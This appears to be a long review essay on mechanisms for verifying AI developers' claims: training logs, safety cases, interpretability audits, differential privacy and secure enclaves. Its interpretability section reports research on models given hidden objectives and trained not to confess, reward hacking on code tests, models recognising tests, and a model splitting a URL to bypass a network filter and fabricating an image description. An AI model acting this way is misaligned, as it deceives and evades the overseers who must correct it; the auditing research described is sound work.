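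The logs become harder to use as they grow. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Much of training also happens without anyone reviewing each action. Auditors will need AI systems to read most of these records, and will then have to decide how much to trust those systems.

The 2020 report may have had a small influence on all this. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions that Jasmine Wang, one of the report's five lead authors, went on to lead a team at the UK institute and then co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme. But the July break-in was the more immediate reason for OpenAI's tighter rules.

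### When the developer writes its own case

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Somebody who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and can produce a long, well-organised document without looking hard for evidence that it isn't.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one BAE Systems prepared for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Only a few years later, in 2006, a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the case had missed the key dangers and left more than 40% of the hazards it listed unresolved. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the case as paperwork. An AI developer whose last five models caused no disaster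 could easily make the same mistake.

Other industries have several remedies, and OpenAI's rules include a weaker version of each.

| Remedy elsewhere | OpenAI's nearest equivalent | What is weaker about it |
|---|---|---|
| An independent assessor examines the case; under IEC 61508, greater danger calls for greater independence | A colleague's dissent report, and access for auditors | The colleague works for OpenAI, and auditors work within an agreed scope |
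| A regulator can refuse permission, as for nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs in Britain | Senior leaders can each veto a run | They all have a stake in the company's success |
| The operator keeps a list of every known hazard, including unresolved ones | Tamper-proof records of what agents did | They show what happened, not which dangers staff were worried about |
| The operator reviews the case at fixed intervals and after major changes | A plan to pause runs if a new problem undermines the case | OpenAI decides which problems are serious enough |

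The dissent report is the most promising item because it pays somebody to look for unfavourable evidence, but it depends heavily on employees feeling free to write a harsh one. In October 2026, shortly after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak and colleagues wrote to its oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They disputed the circulating accounts of why they were dismissed, and did not claim that it was for criticising a safety case. But Wang had helped to run the programme, so her dismissal is unlikely to have encouraged the next author of a dissent report.

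Outside auditors are less exposed to this pressure, but they can only challenge what they see. In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) reported a complaint by Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, that OpenAI was limiting Apollo's assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right because the full terms of the agreement aren't public.

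### No common record of a training run

Frontier developers still have no common way to record training runs so that outsiders can inspect them. The EU's logging articles apply to high-risk systems, which do not automatically include general-purpose models. Developers of general-purpose models must document training and testing and show the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but they write it themselves, so it has the same weakness as a safety case. The international logging standard has a section on logging model development for audits, though most of its logging triggers concern systems already in operation.

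A common record could be fairly short. For each run, it might contain the purpose, start and end times, versions of the data, changes to the rewards, computing power used, every safety test and its result, and every alert and when somebody responded. Auditors could then compare one company's runs with another's, and would notice if a company had left out the tests its model failed. A company could keep the record private and send an auditor the latest fingerprint every day. Developers would object to publishing the record itself, with some reason, because rivals could learn a lot from it. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the run, but would make the record very hard to rewrite after an accident.

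## Interpretability as evidence for auditors

Even a complete log of a training run would not show how the finished model reaches its answers. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and the result is usually too complicated for anyone to read. Interpretability researchers try to understand it, often by examining the model's internals.

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked AI developers and funding bodies to support interpretability research focused on risk assessment and auditing. They expected interpretability to become a key part of audits in sensitive fields, and thought some uses of AI would eventually go ahead only if auditors could adequately understand the model.

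### Insight and faithfulness

The 2020 report proposed judging an explanation by whether it tells the user enough about how the model makes its predictions (insight) and whether it accurately reflects what the model does (faithfulness). How much is enough depends on the user. A regulator may want to know how a lending model treats all applicants, while a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision.

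An explanation can do well on insight and badly on faithfulness. Suppose a bank's model rejects an application, and an interpretability tool gives low income as the reason. The applicant understands this and an auditor finds it sensible. But the model actually relied on the applicant's postcode, which in that city is closely related to race. The auditor could discover this by changing only the postcode and seeing whether the decision changes.

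Brundage and colleagues warned that misleading explanations of this kind could produce "unjustified trust". An auditor with a clear but false explanation is worse off than one with no explanation, who would at least know to keep looking.

Researchers had mostly surveyed users to test whether explanations gave them insight. Testing whether the explanations were faithful to the model was harder because researchers had no correct answers to compare them with. Having those answers would mean already being able to predict what the model would do in all circumstances, which would make an interpretability tool unnecessary.

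### From highlighted words to internal concepts

In 2020, the best-developed interpretability methods explained single predictions from image-recognition systems, typically by highlighting the parts of the input that mattered most. The same approach works on text. If a model labels "Your account closes today. Click here to keep it" as a scam, the method might highlight "today" and "click here". An investigator then knows which words affected the label, but not how the model processed them.

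Newer methods examine activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *on optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes "features", which represent concepts, and "circuits", which combine features into algorithms. In the scam example, researchers might find one feature for urgency, another for links, and a circuit in which the two together activate a third feature for fraud.

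Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (4, 3). If urgency is (1, 0) and links are (0, 1), the activation is four units of urgency plus three of links. But if the dictionary also lists fraud as (1, 1), the activation is also three units of fraud plus one of urgency. Both sums are exact, so finding one doesn't prove that the model uses the concepts in it. A better test is to suppress the urgency feature and see whether the model still labels the message a scam.

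Some recent tools describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to turn an activation into a short description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Anyone can read the descriptions, which is a big advantage for understanding the model. But training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so researchers have to check faithfulness separately.

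### A model with a planted aim

One way to get an answer key is to build a model with a secret and ask people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the most direct test of what the 2020 report had hoped for:

1. They taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models, the scoring programs that rate a model's replies during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
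2. They trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It then exploited others too, including ones this training had never rewarded, so it seemed to have picked up a general aim of pleasing the scoring programs.
3. They trained it not to admit to this aim.
4. They asked four teams who knew nothing about the training to look for worrying behaviour and its cause.

The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all found its hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The successful methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose this aim, and searches of the training data.

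This result was encouraging for auditors and a good argument for giving them deep access. It is weaker evidence for interpretability itself, because the three successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents about the flaws the model was exploiting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later provided stronger evidence. In their automated test on a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with natural language autoencoders did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data.

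Finding a planted aim doesn't show that the same tools would find one that arose by accident. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, note that narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while an aim that emerges naturally may be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise calls it unclear whether tools that work on planted behaviours will work on natural ones. Marks and colleagues also knew which aim had been planted, so they could confirm when a team had found it. An auditor who finds nothing in a new commercial model can't tell whether the model has no hidden aim or the tools missed it.

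### Fifty-six more models

Testing on a single model can't show which tools are best, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it. They also trained every model not to confess, some using only examples and others using a method that also penalised confessions.

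Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated instead. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the target model. Some of these prompts, for example, made the target continue a piece of raw text. The most successful of these tools raised the success rate to 58%. Tools that examined or altered the target's internals helped only with the easiest group of models.

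| How the model learned its behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of adding an internals tool |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Examples | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Demonstrations | Examples | Almost none |
| Descriptions | Examples and penalties | Down 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Examples and penalties | Down 3.8 points |

These averages somewhat understate how well the better tools performed. One of the five, which altered activations to make the model more honest, led models to report faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

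Sparse autoencoders, probably the best-known of the tools, provided little benefit for any group, though they sometimes helped a lot with a single model. The agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to regulation, asked about them and succeeded in 8 runs. With the best prompting tools, it succeeded in 15.

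Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the tests it faced. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming problems, which were a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In the terms of the 2020 report, this was a failure of insight, since the agent didn't understand what the tool had found.

Most of these researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Anthropic has invested heavily in interpretability, so they had little reason to play down its value. Their results seriously weaken the case that access to a model's internals will be enough for an audit.

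### Interpretability before release

Developers have used these tools on real models anyway, and Anthropic has published the most detailed examples. An early one appears in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the company's tests of the new model. When researchers suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. An auditor could use this method to check how far a model's good behaviour depends on recognising tests.

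In early 2026, natural language autoencoders turned up cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods.

Anthropic also used sparse autoencoders on Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". According to *Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, features like these were regularly active when the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of it. The labels should be treated with some caution because they are only someone's best description of a pattern of numbers.

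By June, Anthropic was monitoring its models' internals on a much larger scale. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes probes, simple classifiers that each look for one pattern in a model's activations, such as one associated with dishonesty. Anthropic ran them on every transcript during most of post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. An AI system sorted the flagged transcripts, and people reviewed the worst. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems it found this way. It never used the probes' scores directly as a training signal, which was wise because a model rewarded for low scores might learn to evade the probes and continue misbehaving.

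In one test, Mythos 5 needed data from a website, but its instructions forbade direct internet access. It wrote that it was checking whether the network was reachable, then split the web address into fragments to get past a filter. A natural language autoencoder produced the description "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter" for this step. An auditor could have spotted the trick from the command alone, but the description is evidence that the model used it deliberately.

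In another test, somebody asked the model about an image that wasn't there, and it described one in detail. The autoencoder repeatedly described the model as fabricating. If that is right, the model knew its reply was false, which would matter to an auditor checking a claim that a model doesn't deceive its users. But Anthropic warned that these descriptions can be hallucinations. They show that the model associates its situation with a concept, but they don't establish that it is reasoning about that concept or acting on it.

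Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a narrower analysis. Researchers applied the autoencoder only to transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, and all the activations came from an early version of the model, not the exact version that customers received. The analysis could help explain known bad behaviour, but it was poorly suited to finding a hidden aim in a model that behaved well.

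Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable substitute for examining their internals. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling its written reasoning, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

### An outside interpretability assessor

In each of these examples, a company examined its own models. In November 2026, OpenAI included Goodfire among its embedded assessors to analyse model internals. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) had already reported in September that an internal signal accompanies reward hacking (earning rewards by cheating), and that probes can detect it in real time.

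The arrangement looks less like an audit than its name suggests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the findings are primarily for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this seemed a lot like contract work.

Goodfire's independence is complicated too. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company, which Anthropic already backed. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which counts in its favour. Still, with one frontier developer as an investor and another as a client and possible buyer, it has more conflicts of interest than most assessors. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a sceptical outsider should wait for the published results.

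### How much an auditor can rely on it

Interpretability is most convincing when researchers can change something inside a model and get the result they predicted. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a clear case in which researchers gave two models three hidden aims, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert brand, and located internal features that corresponded to each. Suppressing these features reduced the models' expression of the aims from 100% to zero. This is strong evidence of faithfulness, but the researchers found the features using transcripts in which the models were already pursuing the aims. An auditor who had those transcripts could probably tell that something was wrong without the tool.

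Researchers may also be able to test interpretability tools on natural behaviour, even without an answer key. *Would this change your answer?* measures a tool by how much better an AI agent predicts a model's behaviour with it than without it. Researchers can check these predictions without planting anything in the model. They change the prompt and run the model, much as the auditor of the lending model changed the postcode.

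The poor results for some popular methods may not last, either. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These oracles beat all the earlier interpretability tools on tests with secret-keeping models, but only matched them on a different auditing task. They were also among the best internals tools in AuditBench. The agent in AuditBench was a fairly small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that more capable agents might make better use of the same tools.

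Incomplete coverage is a harder objection to answer. To measure how often Mythos 5 was thinking about how it would be graded, Anthropic ran its autoencoder on 50 randomly chosen tokens, or pieces of text, from the model's output. A sample like that is reasonable for estimating something common, but it could miss a dangerous aim that appears in only a few places. Signs of concealment give an auditor good reason to investigate, but finding none is much weaker evidence unless the auditor knows how often the tools would miss it.

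No frontier developer appears to have made a safety claim that rests mainly on interpretability. Anthropic's June system card listed its behavioural tests as "primary" evidence, and for the September card Anthropic used the model's internals to check how reliable the behavioural assessment was. When METR's reviewers agreed in October that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. A safety case based on interpretability would need good evidence that the tools would have found a dangerous aim if the model had one. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the agent found the hidden behaviour in only 22% of runs on average, even with ten guesses per run.

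## Privacy-preserving machine learning and secure hardware

Developers rarely let their models leave their own machines, which makes it hard for outside auditors to inspect them. Similarly, a hospital can't publish its patients' records so that outsiders can check how a company used them. Two mechanisms in the 2020 report help people prove something about data or a model without revealing the data or model itself. Privacy-preserving machine learning does this mostly with mathematics and software, and secure hardware does it with specially designed chips.

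Brundage and colleagues worried that an employee or hacker might read the raw training data, that a user might extract personal information from the finished model, and that somebody might steal the model. No single technique they described prevents all three.

### Federated learning

Federated learning protects raw data by leaving it where it is. Suppose a company is training a model to predict the next word people type on their phones. Its server sends the current model to many phones, and each phone uses the messages stored there to improve its copy. The phones send back only their changes to the model, and the server combines these changes into a new version. Because the messages stay on the phones, there is no central collection for a hacker to steal.

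The finished model may still have memorised some of the messages, and a user may be able to extract them. Federated learning also doesn't keep the model secret, because every phone receives a copy.

### Differential privacy and the coin-flip survey

Differential privacy addresses memorisation by adding random noise, and it puts a number on how much protection the noise provides. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and for any set *S* of possible results:

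Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*]

In other words, one person's record can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. At ε = 0 the records have no effect on the results, so privacy is complete but the results are useless. Many practical versions add a small number, δ (delta), to the right-hand side, which slightly loosens the limit.

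Brundage and colleagues illustrated the idea with a hypothetical survey that asks 1,000 people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they tell the truth. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

Someone whose true answer is "yes" will say "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" will say "yes" with probability 1/4. The probabilities of saying "no" are reversed. One person's true answer therefore changes the probability of any reply by a factor of 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

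The researchers can still estimate how many people cheated. If the true share is *p*, the expected share of "yes" replies is 3*p*/4 + (1 − *p*)/4, which simplifies to 1/4 + *p*/2. If 400 of the 1,000 people say "yes", then 0.4 = 0.25 + *p*/2, and the estimated true share is 30%.

A "yes" doesn't prove that a particular person cheated, but it raises the chance from 30%, the figure for a random respondent, to 56%. The noise also makes the estimate less precise. Its margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 1,000 honest answers. The researchers would need roughly four and a half times as many people to get the same precision.

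### A language model trained with noise

Developers can train a model in a similar way. At each step they limit how much any one example can change the model, then add noise to the combined change. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Google language model trained this way from the start. It was then the largest openly released model of its kind.

VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Since e² is about 7.4, somebody who thought there was a 50% chance that a passage was in the training data could be at most about 88% sure after studying the model. This is a worst-case limit. To test for memorisation in practice, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, though they had found some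 in every ordinary Gemma model.

The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may be only part of a document, and a person may appear in many documents. The training data could also include up to seven copies of the same document, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. For seven copies, the simplest calculation gives an ε of 14, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of more than a million and so guarantees very little.

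The noise also made the model much worse. VaultGemma scored 11% on a trivia test, while an ordinary Gemma model of the same size scored 40%. Sinha and colleagues judged it comparable overall to non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

A less demanding option is to add noise only during fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training. This protects the fine-tuning data, but the model may already have memorised personal information from the web. A company could then truthfully say it had trained a model "with differential privacy" while leaving most of the training data unprotected. To verify such a claim, an auditor would need to know the values of ε and δ, which stage of training the guarantee covers, and whether it protects a passage, a document or a person.

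### Calculating with data nobody can read

Encrypted computation lets a computer work on data without being able to read it. One version, secure multi-party computation, splits each secret among several computers. Suppose a clinic wants to multiply 42 by 3 without showing 42 to anyone. It gives one server a random number, 817, and another server 225. The two add up to 1,042, and everyone agrees to keep only the last three digits, which leaves 042. Neither server can learn anything about 42 from its own number.

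Each server multiplies its number by 3 and again keeps the last three digits, which gives 451 and 675. The clinic adds these to get 1,126 and drops the first digit to get the answer, 126. Neither server learns the secret unless they share their numbers with each other. More elaborate methods can also hide the multiplier, so the owner of a model can keep the model secret from the owner of the data.

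Methods that hide everything are far slower than ordinary arithmetic, and a large language model needs an enormous number of arithmetic steps. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a security review by the firm NCC Group, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) noted that these methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. They concluded that for the foreseeable future, any practical AI system must process data in readable form, so users must trust whoever made the hardware.

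### How an enclave proves what it is running

A secure enclave is a compromise. The chip processes readable data internally but encrypts whatever it puts in memory, using a temporary key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops. Even the company that runs the data centre shouldn't be able to read the data. But a customer on the other side of the world needs some way to know that a real enclave is at the other end of the connection, running the right software. Remote attestation provides it in four steps, which Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain in detail:

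1. *Root of trust.* The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signatures as genuine.
2. *Measurement.* As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control. Changing any layer would change its fingerprint.
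3. *Signature.* The chip signs a report containing all the fingerprints, a random number that the customer has just sent, and a new public key for encrypting messages to this enclave.
4. *Check.* The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, makes sure that the random number is there (so nobody has reused an old report), and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. If everything matches, the customer encrypts the data with the new key and sends it.

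The fourth step works only if the customer knows which fingerprints to expect. Ideally, the software is open source and anyone who builds it from the published code gets a copy with the same fingerprint. Otherwise the customer knows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what the program does.

### From ordinary processors to AI chips

In 2020, enclaves were available mainly on general-purpose processors. The 2020 report cited an experiment that trained ResNet-32, a small image-recognition model, with and without an enclave. Each pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes with the enclave and 12.3 minutes without it, and the final accuracy was 90.8% with it and 92.4% without it. An enclave does the same arithmetic as an ordinary processor, so the lower accuracy probably had another cause, such as added noise.

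A 5% delay was tolerable, but the largest models needed specialised chips. Brundage and colleagues warned that building enclaves into every new generation of these chips could be very expensive. They asked industry and academia to develop security features for AI chips or, failing that, to establish best practices for secure hardware.

Industry has done the first of these. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor (GPU) to support confidential computing, the industry's name for running programs in enclaves, and its newer Blackwell chips support it too. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company added comparable protection to its AI chips, called TPUs, from the sixth generation onwards. The 2020 report had used TPUs as its example of a chip on which nobody had yet demonstrated such protection.

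Estimates of how much confidential computing slows a GPU vary widely. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found almost no slowdown for the largest model it tested on an H100. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that an H100 produced 45–70% more output without protection when models were repeatedly swapped in and out of its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a gap of 11.5–20.2% with a single model under steady load. The last two papers calculated the gap as a percentage of the protected chip's output, which makes the slowdown look larger. As a percentage of unprotected output, the losses were about 31–41% and 10–17%.

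Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explained much of the variation. They work at the company Confidential.ai, so they may well have an interest in low figures, but they tested carefully, running the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off.

| Chip and task | Share of normal output lost | Source |
|---|---|---|
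| H100, largest model tested | Almost none | *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* |
| H100, one model under steady load | 10–17% | Wang and colleagues |
| H100, swapping models in and out | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| B200, running models with well-configured software | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, running models with standard software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
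| Eight B200s, training a model | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The protection barely slows the calculations, but it does slow communication, because the main processor has to encrypt every instruction it sends to the AI chip. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, producing the next token required about 181 separate instructions, and the protected machine took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one. Recording all the instructions in advance and sending them as a single package reduced this to 1.04 times as long. Training slows down more because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data with one another.

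These studies measured how much the protection reduced output and didn't test whether it worked. Wang and colleagues even had Secure Boot, a related security feature, switched off. But a company with good engineers can now run a large model confidentially and lose a few per cent of its output, roughly the same loss as training a small model confidentially in 2020.

### Shared tools, but not always shared measures

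The 2020 report asked developers to build, share and use tools for privacy-preserving machine learning that include measures of performance against common standards. Developers have shared tools. The VaultGemma team used Google's open libraries for adding noise and calculating ε, and released the model. OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software PySyft lets organisations compute on data they don't share, counts more than 400 contributors.

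Common measures are more of a problem. The four studies of Nvidia chips used different models and workloads, and didn't all calculate the slowdown the same way, so a buyer who read only one could expect almost no slowdown or one of 40%. Differential privacy has less of this problem because ε and δ mean the same thing everywhere. But an ε of 2 for each passage is a much weaker guarantee than an ε of 2 for each person, and a table of ε values could easily leave out which one applies.

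A benchmark for one technique, differential privacy, already existed in 2020. Brundage and colleagues wanted benchmarks that covered the whole field, but they warned that developers might tune their products to the benchmarks and neglect what users need. A modest first step would be a standard form on which every developer states what its guarantee protects, at which stage, against whom, and how much it reduces speed or quality.

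### Apple's and Google's private clouds

The best-known products built on these ideas serve phone users. In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute for AI tasks too demanding for a phone, and ran it on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would also run some new AI tasks on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple would keep its own servers running and that the expansion was in preview over the summer.

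Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It sets up encrypted connections with phones using Google's Project Oak, which the 2020 report had described as a possible way to enforce rules about data. Two of the report's authors, Ben Laurie and Sarah de Haas, worked at Google, and OpenMined thanks them, among others, for supporting PySyft. Work on Oak began before the report, though, so its use in Private AI Compute suggests more that the authors knew the field than that they influenced it.

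Google stated that no one else, "including Google", could access a user's data. It had already paid NCC Group to examine the system. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on the review and found several flaws, including one that might, under particular conditions, reveal who had sent a request, though they considered it hard to exploit. They concluded that the system protected users well against outsiders and rogue employees. But they wrote that Google could still expose user data if it decided to do so "as a whole organization", because it designs the AI chips and runs the central system that decides which servers to trust.

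Anderson and colleagues considered this unavoidable and knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had failed to add. Their finding is still weaker than Google's claim. It gives users good reason to feel reassured about a dishonest technician, but they still have to trust Google itself. Readers of Google's brief alone would probably have missed this distinction, and audits under the 2020 report's proposals were meant to reveal such gaps.

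Apple's arrangement spreads the trust more widely. Hardware from at least two independent companies must attest to the software on any component that could leak user data if compromised. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the machines and promises to publish all the software for inspection. At launch, Google published only fingerprints of its server programs and said experts could inspect the attestation evidence later. Until then, outsiders could confirm that Google had committed to particular programs, but not that a server was running them.

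### Testing a model without seeing it

Enclaves can also help evaluators. A company that sees a test's questions in advance may train its model on them, perhaps by accident, and the model's score will then mean little. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong signs of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Evaluators could avoid the problem by running the model on their own machines, but few companies would hand over a model worth billions of dollars.

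In 2024, OpenMined tried an alternative with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Each side put its secret into an enclave that neither could look inside. For this first attempt, the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes. Computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

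Real secrets followed in August 2026, when Google DeepMind announced what Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe as the first such test of a company's own frontier-class model. AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused questions from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test on harmful content specific to Singapore. The procedure was roughly as follows:

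1. Both sides check the enclave's attestation report.
2. Google uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads its questions and code. Either side may black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
3. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves the test.
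4. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should get them.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator saw the model, and Google saw neither the questions nor the answers. Google can therefore fix a failure only if an evaluator describes it.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the test fell short of the ideal in several ways. Some of Google's code used functions that nobody could inspect or put on the approved list, because rewriting the code would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders couldn't rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system. Google's own service signed and checked the attestation report. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. An evaluator that trusted Google enough to accept all this might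 have been nearly as willing to trust a contract, but the pilot showed what work remains.

Even a perfect version of this test would show only that the model in the enclave answered the questions, not that customers get the same model. A company could therefore submit its best-behaved version. The evaluator could check for this if Google's public servers also ran in enclaves and reported a fingerprint of the model they run, which could be compared with that of the tested model. Secrecy also doesn't stop a company from entering 27 versions and publishing only the best score, as Trask and colleagues note that one developer did on a public leaderboard. To prevent this, the evaluator has to control how many attempts the company gets.

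In March 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to research private evaluations with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The work is meant to inform voluntary standards. Models with trillions of parameters will be harder to test because they need many chips exchanging encrypted data, while the Gemini pilot needed only one Nvidia chip.

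### When the owner of the machine is the one you distrust

Brundage and colleagues already knew that researchers had broken some enclaves, and hoped that attacks would at least require fairly extreme measures. In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech announced an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves. SecurityWeek reported that the attack requires physical access to the machine, and that the stolen keys can also defeat Nvidia's protection. The Hacker News (2025) added that some of the keys came from fully updated machines, and that two other attacks on enclaves had become public only weeks earlier.

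An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge the report on which remote attestation depends. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, describes a forged report that passed at Intel's highest level of trust even though it contained meaningless fingerprints. Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks outside what their enclaves are meant to prevent, and AMD planned no update.

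How much this matters depends on who controls the machine. A criminal who wanted to attack an Apple user's data would have to get into a guarded data centre, which is difficult. But in the Gemini test, the evaluators were hiding their questions from Google, which owned the machine. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to conspire to break the protection, but after the 2025 attacks, a provider with enough skill might manage alone. Nothing suggests that Google tried, and getting caught would badly damage its reputation, but the evaluators were relying on that deterrent as well as on cryptography.

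The two sides could reduce this risk by renting a machine from a company with no stake in the result, or by having an inspector watch over it. In June 2026, Google Cloud made generally available an Intel service that checks attestation reports independently of Google (Lugani and Narjala, 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*), although Google still has physical access to the machine.

Even with better hardware, attestation can prove only which program ran, not that the program is safe. If the approved software lets an administrator log in remotely, the enclave will report the expected fingerprints, and the administrator can then log in and change things. NCC Group found flaws in the Oak software itself, which a genuine enclave would have run as written. An enclave could also prove that a chatbot is the model its developer approved, but the chatbot could still give dangerous advice. Someone has to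 inspect the program or test the model, and attestation then shows that the version they checked is the one in use.

Strong privacy can make some other claims harder to check. Private AI Compute keeps user data only as long as it takes to answer a request, so someone investigating harmful advice from the system would find no log of the conversation. A company could instead keep logs encrypted so that only the user can unlock them, which would let a harmed user produce the evidence.

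### Who wanted confidential computing

Confidential computing spread much faster than most of the 2020 report's other proposals. One explanation is that the demand came from paying customers who wanted to keep their data secret, and that public accountability had little to do with it. Lugani and Narjala quote several Google Cloud customers as evidence of that demand. An executive at Symphony, which serves financial institutions, said that moving such cautious clients to the cloud "would have been impossible" without confidential computing. Another company mentioned customers in healthcare, finance and government. Sellers tend to quote their most enthusiastic customers, but Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla and weren't selling Google's service, also described confidential computing as becoming a practical requirement for sensitive AI work.

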